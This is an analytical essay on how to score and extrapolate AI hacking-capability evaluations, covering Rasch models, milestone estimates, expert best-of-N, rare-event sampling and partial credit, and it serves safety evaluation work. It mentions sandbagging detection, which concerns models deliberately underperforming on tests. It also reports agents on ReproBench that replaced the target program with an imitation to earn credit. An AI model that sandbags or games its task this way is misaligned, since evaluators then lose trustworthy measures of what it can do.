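A single ability score makes sense only if the tasks mostly draw on one skill, or on skills that rise and fall together. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that this may be a better assumption for language models than for people, because language models all learn mainly by predicting text from the internet. It tests this on exam questions from five subjects. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the opposite on their safety benchmarks, where a single underlying factor fitted the data badly and explained 47% of the variation between models, while three factors explained 77%. But refusing a harmful request and answering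 truthfully are different kinds of behaviour, so there was less reason to expect a model that does one well to do the other well.

The CWE-bench tasks are closer to hacking, and the results suggest that solving them takes several skills. No agent leads in all ten classes of weakness. Opus solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, while Astra solved 17 that Opus never did. Some of those 17 may reflect luck or refusals, since each agent had only four attempts and refusals counted as failures. Still, if a developer's hardest tasks all involve one kind of weakness, it shouldn't estimate a model's chance of solving them from an ability score based mainly on other kinds.

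The Rasch model can hide such differences because it estimates ability from only the total number of successes. A model that scored 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4 on the six tasks would also have 29 successes. It would get the same ability estimate of 0.17 and the same predicted success rate of 5.6% on task 6, even though it had solved that task in four of ten attempts. Testers can detect this kind of mismatch with a person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a pattern of results is for a test-taker of the estimated ability.

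Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a person-fit statistic to look for sandbagging, which is deliberately misleading behaviour during a test. They instructed AI models to be unusually cautious only on certain items, and the statistic detected at least 80% of these cases while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. It is less suited to detecting a model that changes its behaviour evenly across a test, because the model's answers then look like those of a model with a different ability. To detect that kind of change, the tester needs an earlier ability estimate for comparison.

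### Attempts that aren't independent

The standard error of 0.36 was calculated as if the 60 attempts were independent. If ten attempts at a task share the same misleading instruction, they may provide only as much evidence as three independent attempts. The standard error would then be 0.66, and the range for task 6 would widen from 3–11% to about 2–18%.

Similar tasks cause the same trouble. METR groups its tasks into about 80 families and gives less weight to each task in a large family. To calculate its intervals, it repeatedly draws random samples of families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts, and refits the curve each time. A six-task ladder is too small for this to work well.

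Models of similar ability can also differ in how consistent they are from one attempt to the next. On CWE-bench, Astra and Opus had average success rates of 64% and 67%, so a Rasch model would predict similar patterns for both. But Astra had mixed results on 44 tasks and Opus on 66. Astra more often solved a task every time or not at all, so retries helped it less. For a model like Astra, four failures on a task are stronger evidence of inability than the Rasch model suggests.

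### The curve beyond the hardest task

Any prediction for a task harder than those a model has solved depends on the shape of the fitted curve in a region with little data. Results on easy tasks can change that shape, as METR found with Opus 4.6. When METR altered the results so that Opus succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve slope gently, which also raised the predicted success rate on very long tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and the horizon shorter.

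The same thing could happen on a hacking ladder, where a careless mistake on task 1 might raise a model's predicted success rate on task 6 if the tester lets the slope vary. METR tried curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, and several other shapes, and found that reasonable choices could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Giving every AI model the same slope best predicted results on unseen families of tasks. That is a good reason to use a common slope where data are scarce, but the unseen families covered the same range of lengths as the others. METR's set had no task longer than 30 hours, so the comparison couldn't show which curve was right for longer tasks.

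The choice of tasks can matter even more than the choice of curve. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. A few machine learning research tasks accounted for almost all of the change.

### What the model takes ability to be

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that every way of scoring a test assumes a theory of what capability is, and that evaluators rarely state theirs. Reporting an average score treats capability as average performance on a chosen set of questions, while IRT treats it as a hidden quantity that produces successes according to a particular equation. Researchers often adopt IRT to save money by running fewer tasks, and Jo and Wilson argue that they change what the result means without acknowledging it.

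They also object that these theories come from research on people and treat mistakes as random noise. An AI model's mistakes often have systematic causes, such as the wording of a question. In their tests of seven small language models, average scores and IRT ranked the models similarly, but the same average score could correspond to different abilities on different benchmarks.

One alternative they describe is a theory in which a test-taker either has or lacks each of several skills, and a task requires all the skills on its list. This is close to the idea that task 6 is a barrier, and it gives a different answer for the running example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that task 6 requires a skill the model has a 50% chance of having, given everything known before the test. The model would succeed 30% of the time with the skill and 1% of the time without it, through a lucky shortcut. After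 ten failures, the probability that the model has the skill falls to 3%, and its expected success rate on the next attempt is 1.9%.

The Rasch estimate was 5.6%, but the more important difference between the Rasch model and the skills theory is how much the ten failures on task 6 count. Those failures lowered the Rasch estimate only from 6.0%, whereas they lowered the skills theory's estimate from 15.5%. A developer who wants to rely on a ceiling failure would prefer the skills theory, and should therefore have to defend it.

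Jo and Wilson consider two replies to their argument. The first is that benchmarks are practical tools for comparing systems quickly and need no theory behind them. They accept that such tools are legitimate but answer that using one still involves assumptions about which differences matter, and that these assumptions cause problems when someone reuses the score for another purpose. A safety case reuses scores in this way. The second reply is that a test should predict what happens in practice, whatever its scores mean. Jo and Wilson agree that prediction matters but think an explicit theory helps explain what a test is predicting and why it fails. This seems right for a ceiling failure, because there may be no real-world outcomes to check against until the harm has occurred.

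They recommend repeating the analysis under another plausible theory where possible. In the running example, a tester could also run task 6 another 80 times. If the success rate is 5.6%, the chance that all 80 attempts fail is about 1%, or about 10% if the rate is at the bottom of the Rasch range. Under the skills theory, with the same invented numbers, the chance is more than 40%.

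## Estimating success on a whole attack from its stages

Running task 6 another 80 times would help show whether the model is unable to complete it or has only been unlucky. But if task 6 is a whole attack on a company network, most of those runs might end in the opening stages and provide no information about the later ones. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a cheaper approach, the milestone method, which tests the stages separately and combines the results. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) checked the method's estimates against complete runs.

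### Splitting a task into milestones

A milestone is a defined intermediate point in a task, such as gaining access to the first machine. The tester lists the milestones in order and starts the model at each one as if it had already done everything before it. The estimated success rate for the whole task is the product of the stage rates:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance that a model reaches the second milestone once it has reached the first. DeepMind used a human-written "golden" solution to the earlier stages to create the starting point for a later one. Højmark and colleagues instead continued from the model's own successful runs.

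Suppose a task has five stages and the model passes each one 30% of the time. Its success rate on the whole task is 0.24%, or about 1 in 410. A hundred complete attempts would all fail 78% of the time, and on average fewer than one of them would reach the fifth stage. If the tester instead makes a hundred attempts at each stage, about 30 should succeed at each. Multiplying the five measured success rates gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.08 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for a hundred complete attempts. The amount of testing is similar, because each stage is only part of the task.

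Højmark and colleagues prove that this advantage is general. With N complete attempts and a true success rate of p, the variance of the measured rate is p(1 − p)/N. With N attempts at each stage, the variance of the product of the measured stage rates is roughly p²/N times the sum of (1/pᵢ − 1) over the stages, where pᵢ is the success rate at stage i. This variance is never larger than the variance from complete attempts, as long as the true stage rates multiply to p.

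### Small gains at every stage

The same multiplication explains how a model can go from steady failure to frequent success without improving much at any one stage.

| Success rate at each stage | Whole task with 5 stages | Whole task with 32 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.8% | less than 0.00001% |
| 90% | 59% | 3.4% |
| 98% | 90% | 52% |

A model that passes each of 32 stages 90% of the time would fail ten complete attempts in a row about 70% of the time. A successor that passes each stage 98% of the time would fail all ten in less than one in a thousand sets of ten attempts. A tester who ran only complete attempts might see zero successes out of ten for the first model and five out of ten for the second, and would have had no warning of the change.

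As a rough example, the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished the 32-step range "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. If all the steps were equally hard, the success rate per step would have to rise from 96.3% to 98.4% to produce that improvement. McFadyen and colleagues describe the same steps as nine milestones, and on the same assumption the success rate per milestone would have to rise from 87% to 94%. A success rate per stage therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of stages.

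*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the formula to find how many steps a model can complete with probability s. If the model succeeds at each step with probability p, that number is ln s / ln p. At 98% per step, it has an even chance of completing 34 steps, and at 99%, 69 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the number of steps, so progress can look slow on short tasks while the model is improving quickly on long ones.

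This formula works best when the steps are alike. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a disc-moving puzzle in which the error rate per step stayed stable as the puzzle grew, so a random sample of steps was a sensible way to estimate reliability before a long run. The steps of an attack differ from one another much more than the steps of that puzzle do.

Experimental evidence also suggests that repeated failure can come from unreliable steps. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on single operations in invented algebra systems, then tested them on problems that chain two to five operations. Before training, the models had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training on single operations alone, they solved 22.6% of those problems at least one time in eight, and their success rate on that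 22.6% averaged about 60%. They still solved the rest less than one time in eight, so unreliable steps explain only some of the repeated failures.

### One stage at zero

If the success rate at one stage is zero, so is the product. With four stages at 98% and one at zero, raising the four to 100% would leave the product at zero. This is the barrier interpretation of task 6, and stage tests can support it by showing where the model stops.

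But ten failures at the blocked stage are consistent with a success rate of up to 26% there. With the other four stages at 98%, the rate for the whole task could then be as high as 24%. The tester should use any further attempts on the blocked stage, since a hundred straight failures would lower the upper limit for the whole task to less than 3%. Even if the model could never complete the blocked stage alone, a person who could do that stage by hand and leave the other four to the model would succeed 92% of the time.

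### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues chose ten tasks that should suit the milestone method because each part depends on the one before. Agents built on GPT-4o, or on the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo for some tasks, had to use a terminal, run Python code, and solve logic and mathematics problems. In one task, a scavenger hunt, the agent had to solve a puzzle in one file to find the next file. Each task had two to eight milestones, and the agent had to submit an answer at each one.

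The researchers made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 runs at each milestone. A run at a later milestone continued a randomly chosen successful run from the stage before, with whatever was left of that run's 30-message limit. An agent that had wasted messages early therefore had fewer left, as in a complete run.

They scored the complete runs in two ways. Strict scoring required the right answer at every milestone, in order, as the milestone method assumes. Outcome scoring counted only the final answer. The table also includes their results for expert best-of-N, another DeepMind method, which estimates the success rate with a human's help.

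| Task | Complete runs, strict scoring | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Complete runs, outcome scoring | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 1% | 0.1% (0.3%) | 3% | 0.8% |
| Debugging program | 30% | 36.4% (45.2%) | 40% | 5.0% |
| Marathon pace | 20% | 17.6% (23.2%) | 25% | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence | 72% | 66.6% (75.3%) | 76% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa | 38% | 31.7% (39.8%) | 48% | 1.7% |
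| Scavenger hunt | 46% | 39.2% (47.7%) | 79% | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 73% | 76.9% (84.4%) | 95% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci square | 27% | 24.8% (32.8%) | 29% | 1.7% |
| Freon volume | 58% | 55.6% (64.9%) | 91% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 95.2% (96.6%) | 96% | 0.4% |

With strict scoring, the success rate from complete runs fell outside the milestone estimate's 97.5% interval for only one task, the agent script. Its 1% rate came from a single success, so luck may explain part of the miss. With outcome scoring, the rate was above the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the milestone estimate was too low for all ten.

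Two of the seven misses, on the marathon and Collatz tasks, are smaller than two percentage points, which is well within the sampling error of a rate measured from 100 runs. Others are far too large to be sampling error. On the freon task, the agent got the right final answer in 91% of runs, but the milestone method's upper limit was 65%.

### Successes the milestones leave out

Both scores come from the same complete runs, so the gap between them is the share of runs that reached the right final answer without meeting every milestone in order. On the freon task, a third of all runs did this.

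An agent can do the steps in a different order, skip one, or use a method nobody planned for. On the marathon task, the researchers expected a calculation in kilometres per hour, and the model worked in marathons per hour. Højmark and colleagues add that someone debugging a large program can often start with any of several bugs. *Last Step Matters* (2026) also reports that research agents frequently abandon one line of search for another, so low confidence midway through a task doesn't mean the agent will fail.

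A network attack can follow many routes. Suppose the milestones describe a route with a 5% chance of success, and three other routes, independent of it and of each other, have a 10% chance each. A model that could try all four would succeed 31% of the time. If the milestone route contained a stage the model couldn't complete, the milestone estimate would be zero, but the true rate would still be 27%. Failure at a stage is therefore good evidence that a model can't carry out the attack only if every route passes through that stage. A tester can check this by looking for runs in which any model completed the attack without reaching that stage's milestone. On a range with no planted route, such as Zero Energy, it may be hard to list the necessary milestones.

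In a safety case, underestimating an agent's chance of success is more dangerous than overestimating it, because the developer may release the agent without the safeguards it needs. A business that makes the same mistake may just miss out on a useful tool. Retries can widen the gap between the estimated and true risk. If the estimated success rate is 1% per attempt and the true rate is 5%, an attacker with 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, not the 18% implied by the estimate.

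More testing doesn't correct this error, because the interval accounts for luck in the runs but not for missing routes. With 10,000 runs per milestone on the freon task, the interval would shrink around a figure near 56%, and the agent's actual success rate would be even further outside it.

### Turning an expert's choices into a probability

When a model never passes a milestone, DeepMind falls back on a method called expert best-of-N. At each step, the model generates N possible actions, and the tester sorts them from most to least probable, using the probability the model assigns them. A human expert then selects the first one that seems likely to make progress. The further down the list the expert goes, the more help the model has received.

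The method measures this help in bits of information. Choosing the action in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, and the estimated success rate is 2 to the power of minus the total number of bits. Equivalently, each step multiplies the estimate by a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first action on the list, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The weights on an endless list add up to 1, so they can serve as prior probabilities for which position the expert will choose.

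For example, if the expert chooses the first action, then the first again, then the third, the help totals about 5.6 bits. The estimated success rate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or 2.1%.

The weights are much too low for easy steps. If every action on the list would make progress, the expert chooses the first, and the estimate still falls by half. Ten such steps reduce it to about 0.1%, even for a model that would never fail them. Højmark and colleagues compare the method with importance sampling, which samples rare outcomes more often and then corrects for the oversampling. The correct weight for an action is the probability that the model would take it unaided, divided by the probability of that action when the expert selects. For a step where nearly anything works, that ratio should be close to 1.

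In their test, the expert guided three runs per task, choosing from 16 actions at each step. All ten estimates were too low. The closest in relative terms, for the agent script, was about a quarter of the true rate. For repeated doubling, the estimate was 0.4% and the agent's actual success rate was 96%. Eight first choices would give that estimate, since (1/2)⁸ is 0.4%. The researchers had left failed runs out of the average, which should have raised the estimates.

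No other formula for converting bits into success rates would solve the problem, because a trivial final step, such as printing "hello world", adds at least one bit but barely changes the chance of success. With enough trivial steps, an easy task would have the same total as a hard one. The researchers also had the expert count how many of the suggested actions would make progress, and the estimates came much closer to the true rates. That version assumes the rejected actions could never have led to success, which is doubtful for a model that corrects its own mistakes.

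Expert best-of-N can still be useful for finding out what a model might do with help, including on tasks that have no natural milestones. A person has to read a list of options at every step, so the method takes a lot of time on long tasks.

### Starting from someone else's good work

The milestone method can also make a model look more capable than it is. A human-written solution to the early stages may be tidier than the model's own, which makes the next stage easier. On the agent script task, only seven of the 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions, and continuing from those gave the estimate of 0.1%. When the researchers started the second stage from a human-written solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%, more than four times the rate in complete runs under strict scoring.

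Sinha and colleagues tested a similar effect directly. They asked models to keep a running total of numbers from a list and altered the record of each model's earlier answers. With an error-free record, the largest models were still almost perfect after 100 turns. When the researchers inserted more wrong answers, the models made more new mistakes. Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't have this weakness, so the effect may matter less for current agents, which generally also reason before answering.

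Starting a model from too favorable a position exaggerates the danger, which is the safer mistake for a safety claim. But a tester can't rely on that overestimate to offset the routes the test leaves out, and a clean starting point can also hide a model's ability to recover from errors. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared a small model trained on tasks with many steps with its untrained version. From the same intermediate states, the trained model chose the better next action only 46.8% of the time on a programming task and 42.8% in a navigation game. It still completed more tasks overall, apparently because it was better at recovering from errors. The trained model completed 38.5% of the programming tasks when started just after a mistake the researchers had inserted, compared with 22.9% for the untrained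 model.

Stage tests that always begin from correct work could miss much of that improvement. Recovering from errors can also raise the success rate on long tasks. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 90% of the time would complete the whole task 3.4% of the time if it repaired none of its errors, and 19% of the time if it repaired half of them.

### When every stage fails

DeepMind tested two Gemini 1.0 models on a four-milestone task, with ten runs per milestone, and both models failed every run. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues note in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) that DeepMind still reported an upper limit below 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task. Forty failures at the whole task would have been consistent with a success rate as high as about 9%. DeepMind's limit is much lower because it comes from multiplying four small probabilities.

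That calculation can be badly wrong if the same hidden cause affects every stage. Suppose half of the possible instructions let a model pass all four stages and the other half let it pass none. If the tester picks new instructions for every run, each stage will have a success rate of about 50%, and multiplying the four rates gives about 6% for the whole task. An attacker who uses the same instructions for all four stages will succeed 50% of the time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a two-stage version of this problem to show that limits on stage success rates have to hold after any history of earlier successes and failures, not just on average.

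The risk from repeated attempts depends on how much progress an attacker loses after a failure. Suppose an attack has four stages, each attempt at a stage has a 10% chance of success, and the attacker can make 100 attempts in total. If every failure sends the attacker back to the first stage, the chance of completing the attack is just under 1%. If the attacker keeps all progress, the chance is over 99%.

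The researchers use this reasoning and DeepMind's forty failures to estimate how many stage attempts an attacker could make before the chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at a 97.5% confidence level. The estimate is 185 if each failure erases all progress and 10 if it erases none. An intruder who has stolen a password can often keep using it after failing at the next stage, so the lower figure seems closer to many real attacks. Both figures assume that there are no other routes and that the model is at least as likely to succeed from the prepared states as in a real attack, neither of which the stage tests can confirm.

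### Estimating rare successes without fixed milestones

Højmark and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from fields that have long had to estimate rare events. The milestone method resembles subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate the chance of a structural failure by dividing the failure into a series of more likely events. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies subset simulation to language models, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a related technique, adaptive multilevel splitting. Both use a score to set the intermediate levels during the test, so nobody has to list the steps in advance.

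Weighted ensemble sampling, one of the methods Højmark and colleagues suggested, also deals with the problem of unplanned routes. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapted it to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. The model begins many outputs at once, each with an equal share of the total probability. At intervals, the program groups the unfinished outputs by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It copies outputs in the promising groups and drops some from the crowded ones, adjusting the shares so that each group keeps its total. For example, if an output with a 1% share becomes four copies, each copy gets 0.25%. The final estimate is the sum of the shares of the outputs in which the event occurs.

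Liu, Didier and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average however the program forms the groups, though poor groups make it noisier. A poor list of milestones can make the estimate wrong even on average. A single test can still return zero if no output reaches the event. The experiments involved text, such as toxic stories. To use the method on a hacking agent, a tester would have to copy the simulated network and the agent's history every time the program copied an attempt.

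*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling. It alters a model's parameters to make a rare event common, then corrects for this by multiplying each result by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For one type of event, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The larger model tested had only about 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were properties of text, such as whether particular tokens appeared.

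The weight for a whole output is a product over all its tokens, so small differences between the two models build up as the output gets longer. An attempt at a cyber range can use tens of millions of tokens. Both methods also keep the prompt fixed, so even an accurate estimate of a one-in-a-million probability wouldn't show what the model could do with better instructions.

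## Scoring partial progress, and whether it warns of full success

Instead of using milestones to estimate a probability, a tester can simply count how many a failed attempt reached and award partial credit. This can help tell apart models that almost never succeed. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of software engineering tasks, four models earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. Their average partial credit ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly ahead of the other three. For a safety argument, the harder question is whether such a score also shows that full success is near, which depends first on what the score counts.

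### Answering questions on the way to the flag

Zhang and colleagues divided Cybench tasks into subtasks, which are questions with definite answers. In one task, the model has to get past a login page protected by one-time passwords. The questions are which file contains the account details, which file contains the flaw, which operator in that file is at fault, what kind of value exploits it, and finally what the flag is. The model gets up to five turns and one answer for each question, then moves on to the next whether or not its answer was right.

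Zhang and colleagues report three scores. The unguided score is the share of flags the model captures without the questions, the guided score is the share it captures with them, and the subtask score is the share of questions it answers.

A subtask score of 60% on the login task means the model answered three of the five questions. It doesn't show whether the flag was one of them. In Zhang and colleagues' example run, GPT-4o missed the second question but answered the other four, including the flag, and scored 80%. If it had missed only the flag, it would also have scored 80%.

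Subtask scores were much higher than the models' success rates on whole tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 46.8% on the subtasks but captured only 10% of the flags, with or without the questions. One reason is that early questions tend to be easier than the last one. The questions also help by showing the model what to look for and in what order, and they can even give away answers. In the login task, the third question contains the filename that answers the second, so GPT-4o's mistake did not hurt it later. Guided runs could also be longer, since five turns for each of five questions gave the model 25 turns, compared with 15 in an unguided run.

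The questions didn't help every model capture the flag. GPT-4o's share of flags rose from 12.5% to 17.5%, and it solved a task that had taken the fastest human team 52 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share fell from 17.5% to 15%. With 40 tasks and one attempt at each, these changes are a gain of two tasks and a loss of one, which could easily be luck.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a description of its tests on longer attacks, notes that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put tasks in sequence, choose between branches, or fix problems they caused. Guiding questions spare the model much of this. A subtask score is therefore better evidence about a model working with someone who knows the steps than about a model working alone.

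### Counting steps and weighting them

On a cyber range, the model works without guidance, and AISI counts the steps it completes. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, so a score of 60% would mean the model completed about 19 on average. The score would not be the model's chance of finishing all 32, and it would equal the share of the work done only if every step took equal effort.

Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, also gave every step equal weight. They took ten hacking challenges, each with a single solution path, and derived checkpoints from published solutions. The best of ten models reached 35% of the checkpoints on average, although no model had captured a final flag in preliminary tests. One language model summarised each run's log and another judged which checkpoints the run had reached, so errors by either could affect the 35% figure. The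 researchers checked the second model's judgements against human ones before relying on them.

An alternative is to weight each step by how long it takes a person. Suppose an attack has five steps, which take an expert 1, 1, 1, 2 and 15 hours. A model that completes the first three has done 60% of the steps but only 15% of the hours. If it must do the steps in order, a failed attempt cannot score more than 25% by hours. An average of 60% would then mean that the model had completed the whole attack in at least 47% of its attempts.

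Other weights reflect how serious or difficult a result is. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) scores each flaw a participant finds by its technical complexity and severity, and gives the most severe flaws disproportionately more weight. Full credit for exploitation requires a working exploit. One participant could score 60% of another's total by finding either a single critical flaw or many minor ones.

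*PentestJudge* (2025) breaks a penetration test, an authorised attack to find weaknesses, into a tree of yes-or-no questions. Each branch's score is a weighted average of the scores below it, using weights the designer chooses. If two branches have equal weight, and one has ten easy questions while the other has a single hard one, the hard question counts for half the total. Another designer could reasonably give it a tenth, so readers need the weights as well as the score.

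### Where the difficulty sits

Equal weights are most misleading when a few late steps are much harder than the rest. Irregular's SOLVE+ scores for the imitation APT29 operation are an example. The formula for the whole operation adds up exponentials of the step scores, so each step's share of the difficulty can be calculated. The seventh and eighth of the ten steps, with scores of 3.0 and 3.4, account for about half of the difficulty before the addition for planning, while the ninth, with a score of 0.8, accounts for about 1%.

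A late step can also look harder than it is, because a run may arrive there with little of its token budget left.

*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 30 known flaws in the software of internet-connected devices. The agent received only the flaw's catalogue number. Gathering information, obtaining the device's software, unpacking it and identifying the flawed program were worth 15 points each, out of 100. Running the program and triggering the flaw were worth 20 points each. An agent could therefore score 60% without running the flawed program.

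Each model had three tries at each flaw, and He and colleagues counted the best one. Only 11 of the 150 pairings of model and flaw earned nearly full credit for running the program, so the fifth phase stopped almost every attempt. Eight of those 11 also finished, earning nearly full credit for triggering the flaw. The average overall score was still 51 out of 100, partly because a written plan counted for a fifth of it.

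The main obstacle can also come early. For five of the 30 flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored over 50 points for its plan but under 15 for carrying it out, because it never obtained the device's software.

### Conditions that come first

In 45.3% of the 450 runs, agents that had difficulty with the fifth phase replaced the real program with an imitation and attacked that instead. He and colleagues gave these runs no points for the last two phases. Without that rule, an agent could have earned up to 40 points for exploiting a flaw it had built itself.

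*ExpertCrowd-SWE* scores each run by the weighted sum of the criteria it meets, with two exceptions. A run that fails a "gate" scores zero, and a run that fails a "blocker" can't score above a cap, such as 60%. A run that scores 60% may therefore have met 60% of the weighted criteria, or 95% of them while missing something essential. An average of 60% could also come from a model that does perfect work in 60% of its runs and fails a gate in the rest.

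*CyberPersistBench* (2026), which tests whether an attacker's access survives events such as a restart, has six levels and counts a level only if the run has also met every level before it. A run that meets all the levels except the third gets credit for two. This prevents a model from collecting points for unconnected successes, but it also hides the model's skills at later levels, which a person could use by doing the third part themselves. The strictest condition would be to require the final flag before giving any credit, which would reduce the score to pass or fail.

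### Two models with the same average

Suppose task 6 in the running example has ten steps that an attacker must complete in order. Two models attempt it ten times each.

| | Steps completed in each attempt | Average | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 60% | 0 |
| Model B | 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 9, 10, 10, 10 | 60% | 3 |

On a ten-step task, Model A always completes six steps and stalls at step 7. Model B fails at random, with the same probability p of passing each step, so it completes p + p² + … + p¹⁰ steps on average. To match Model A's six steps, p must be about 90.5%. Model B's chance of completing all ten steps, p¹⁰, is then 37%.

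The average and the number of completions together can often distinguish the two models, though the average alone can't. A model that fails at random and averages six of the ten steps would fail ten attempts in a row only 1% of the time. Ten failures averaging six steps are therefore good evidence of a stall. Ten failures averaging four steps are much weaker evidence, because a model that fails at random with that average would fail ten in a row 21% of the time.

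The two models are also likely to improve in different ways. If model B's failure rate at each step halves, its chance of completing the task rises from 37% to 61%. Model A could go from never finishing to nearly always finishing once it can do step 7, provided it can already do steps 8 to 10 reliably. No attempt has reached those steps, so the tester would have to start model A at step 8 to find out.

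### Did partial progress give warning?

AISI's record allows a rough check. The table shows three tests that no model could complete at first.

| Test | Before the first completion | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level CTF tasks | No successes before April 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview succeeds 73% of the time in April 2026 |
| The Last Ones (32 steps) | Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averages 16 steps | Mythos Preview averages 22 steps and finishes 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 |
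| Cooling Tower (7 steps) | Mythos Preview gets stuck in April 2026 | A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finishes 3 of 10 attempts in May 2026 |

Suppose that Opus had been failing at random on The Last Ones, like model B, and that all 32 steps were equally hard. Its average of 16 steps would imply a 95.3% success rate per step and a 22% chance of finishing, or about two completions in ten attempts. Opus had none, which would happen by luck about 9% of the time. On the same assumptions, Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps would imply a 46% chance of finishing, and it finished 30% of its attempts. Opus's average was compatible both with random failure, under which completions would have been expected slightly before they came, and with stalling, under which none would have been expected until the obstacle disappeared.

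Mythos Preview's failed attempts also got little further than Opus's. The model completed about 220 steps over ten attempts, and the three successful attempts made up 96 of those. The seven failures therefore averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus. Most of the rise in the average, from 16 steps to 22, came from the three successes. A tester waiting for failed attempts to get gradually closer to step 32 would have had almost no warning.

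The effect of a larger token budget was a better sign of full success. McFadyen and colleagues found that Opus was still completing more steps as it approached the cap of 100 million tokens, so the limited budget may partly explain why it had no full completions. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had levelled off by then, at a high average number of steps.

The April attempts on Cooling Tower stalled in the IT sections, which was useful to know because AISI had seen the same model complete a 32-step attack on an IT network. That made the obstacle look temporary, although this is easier to see afterwards. Cooling Tower has only seven steps but remained unsolved after the 32-step range had been completed, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty.

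According to AISI, the checkpoint that first completed Cooling Tower also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for an earlier checkpoint. The increase could be luck, since two checkpoints with the same success rate would show a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, so the increase probably reflects greater ability. Anyone reporting a partial-credit score should therefore name the checkpoint as well as the model.

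AISI scores CTF tasks as solved or not solved, so only results on easier tasks could have given warning. In December 2024, four months before the period in which expert-level successes began, US AISI and UK AISI found that o1 solved 79% of tasks in the non-expert tier at least once in ten attempts, but fewer than half of those in the apprentice tier. Expert tasks are two tiers above apprentice ones, so success on them would not have seemed close. But UK AISI had only two expert tasks then, so solving either one would have ended the run of failures.

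An average over all the CTF tasks would probably have understated the improvement on the hardest ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models could solve more tasks and solved them more consistently, and that both gains were greater on harder tasks. AISI mentions a similar change in Irregular's tests, where success on hard tasks rose from near zero to roughly 60%. The later jump on AISI's Zero Energy range was even more abrupt.

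AISI began tracking hacking skills in 2023, so models failed the expert tasks for up to two years of testing. Opus's result on The Last Ones remained the best for about two months, and Cooling Tower went from unsolved to solved in about one month. These periods don't show that failures are becoming shorter-lived, because models were already much stronger by the time of the later tests. But a safety case that relied on results from either range and was reviewed yearly would have been out of date for most of the year.

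### Evidence from other benchmarks

Cybench offers another check, because US AISI later used it to retest three of the models Zhang and colleagues had tested, with more turns and better tools. The model versions may not have been identical.

| | Subtask score, 2024 | Flags captured unguided, 2024 | Flags captured per attempt, later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 46.8% | 10.0% | 25.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.9% | 17.5% | 26.2% |
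| GPT-4o | 28.7% | 12.5% | 21.0% |

In 2024, o1-preview captured the fewest flags of the three models but had the highest subtask score. In the later test, which used a better set-up, it almost matched Claude and was well ahead of GPT-4o. Its subtask score was a better predictor of this result than its success rate. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but partial credit should provide this kind of warning.

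The results from He and colleagues are less encouraging. The average score identified the strongest model but did not help predict which of the others would occasionally succeed. GLM-5.2 had the highest average, 64.6, and triggered the most flaws, five out of 30. MiMo-V2.5 had the second-highest average, 52.9, but triggered none, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had the lowest, 43.6, and triggered one.

### Reporting partial credit

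A report should first give the number of full completions out of all attempts, and then separately give the average progress of the failed attempts. If the average includes completions, they raise it, as they did for Mythos Preview, and a reader may think the failed attempts are getting closer to success.

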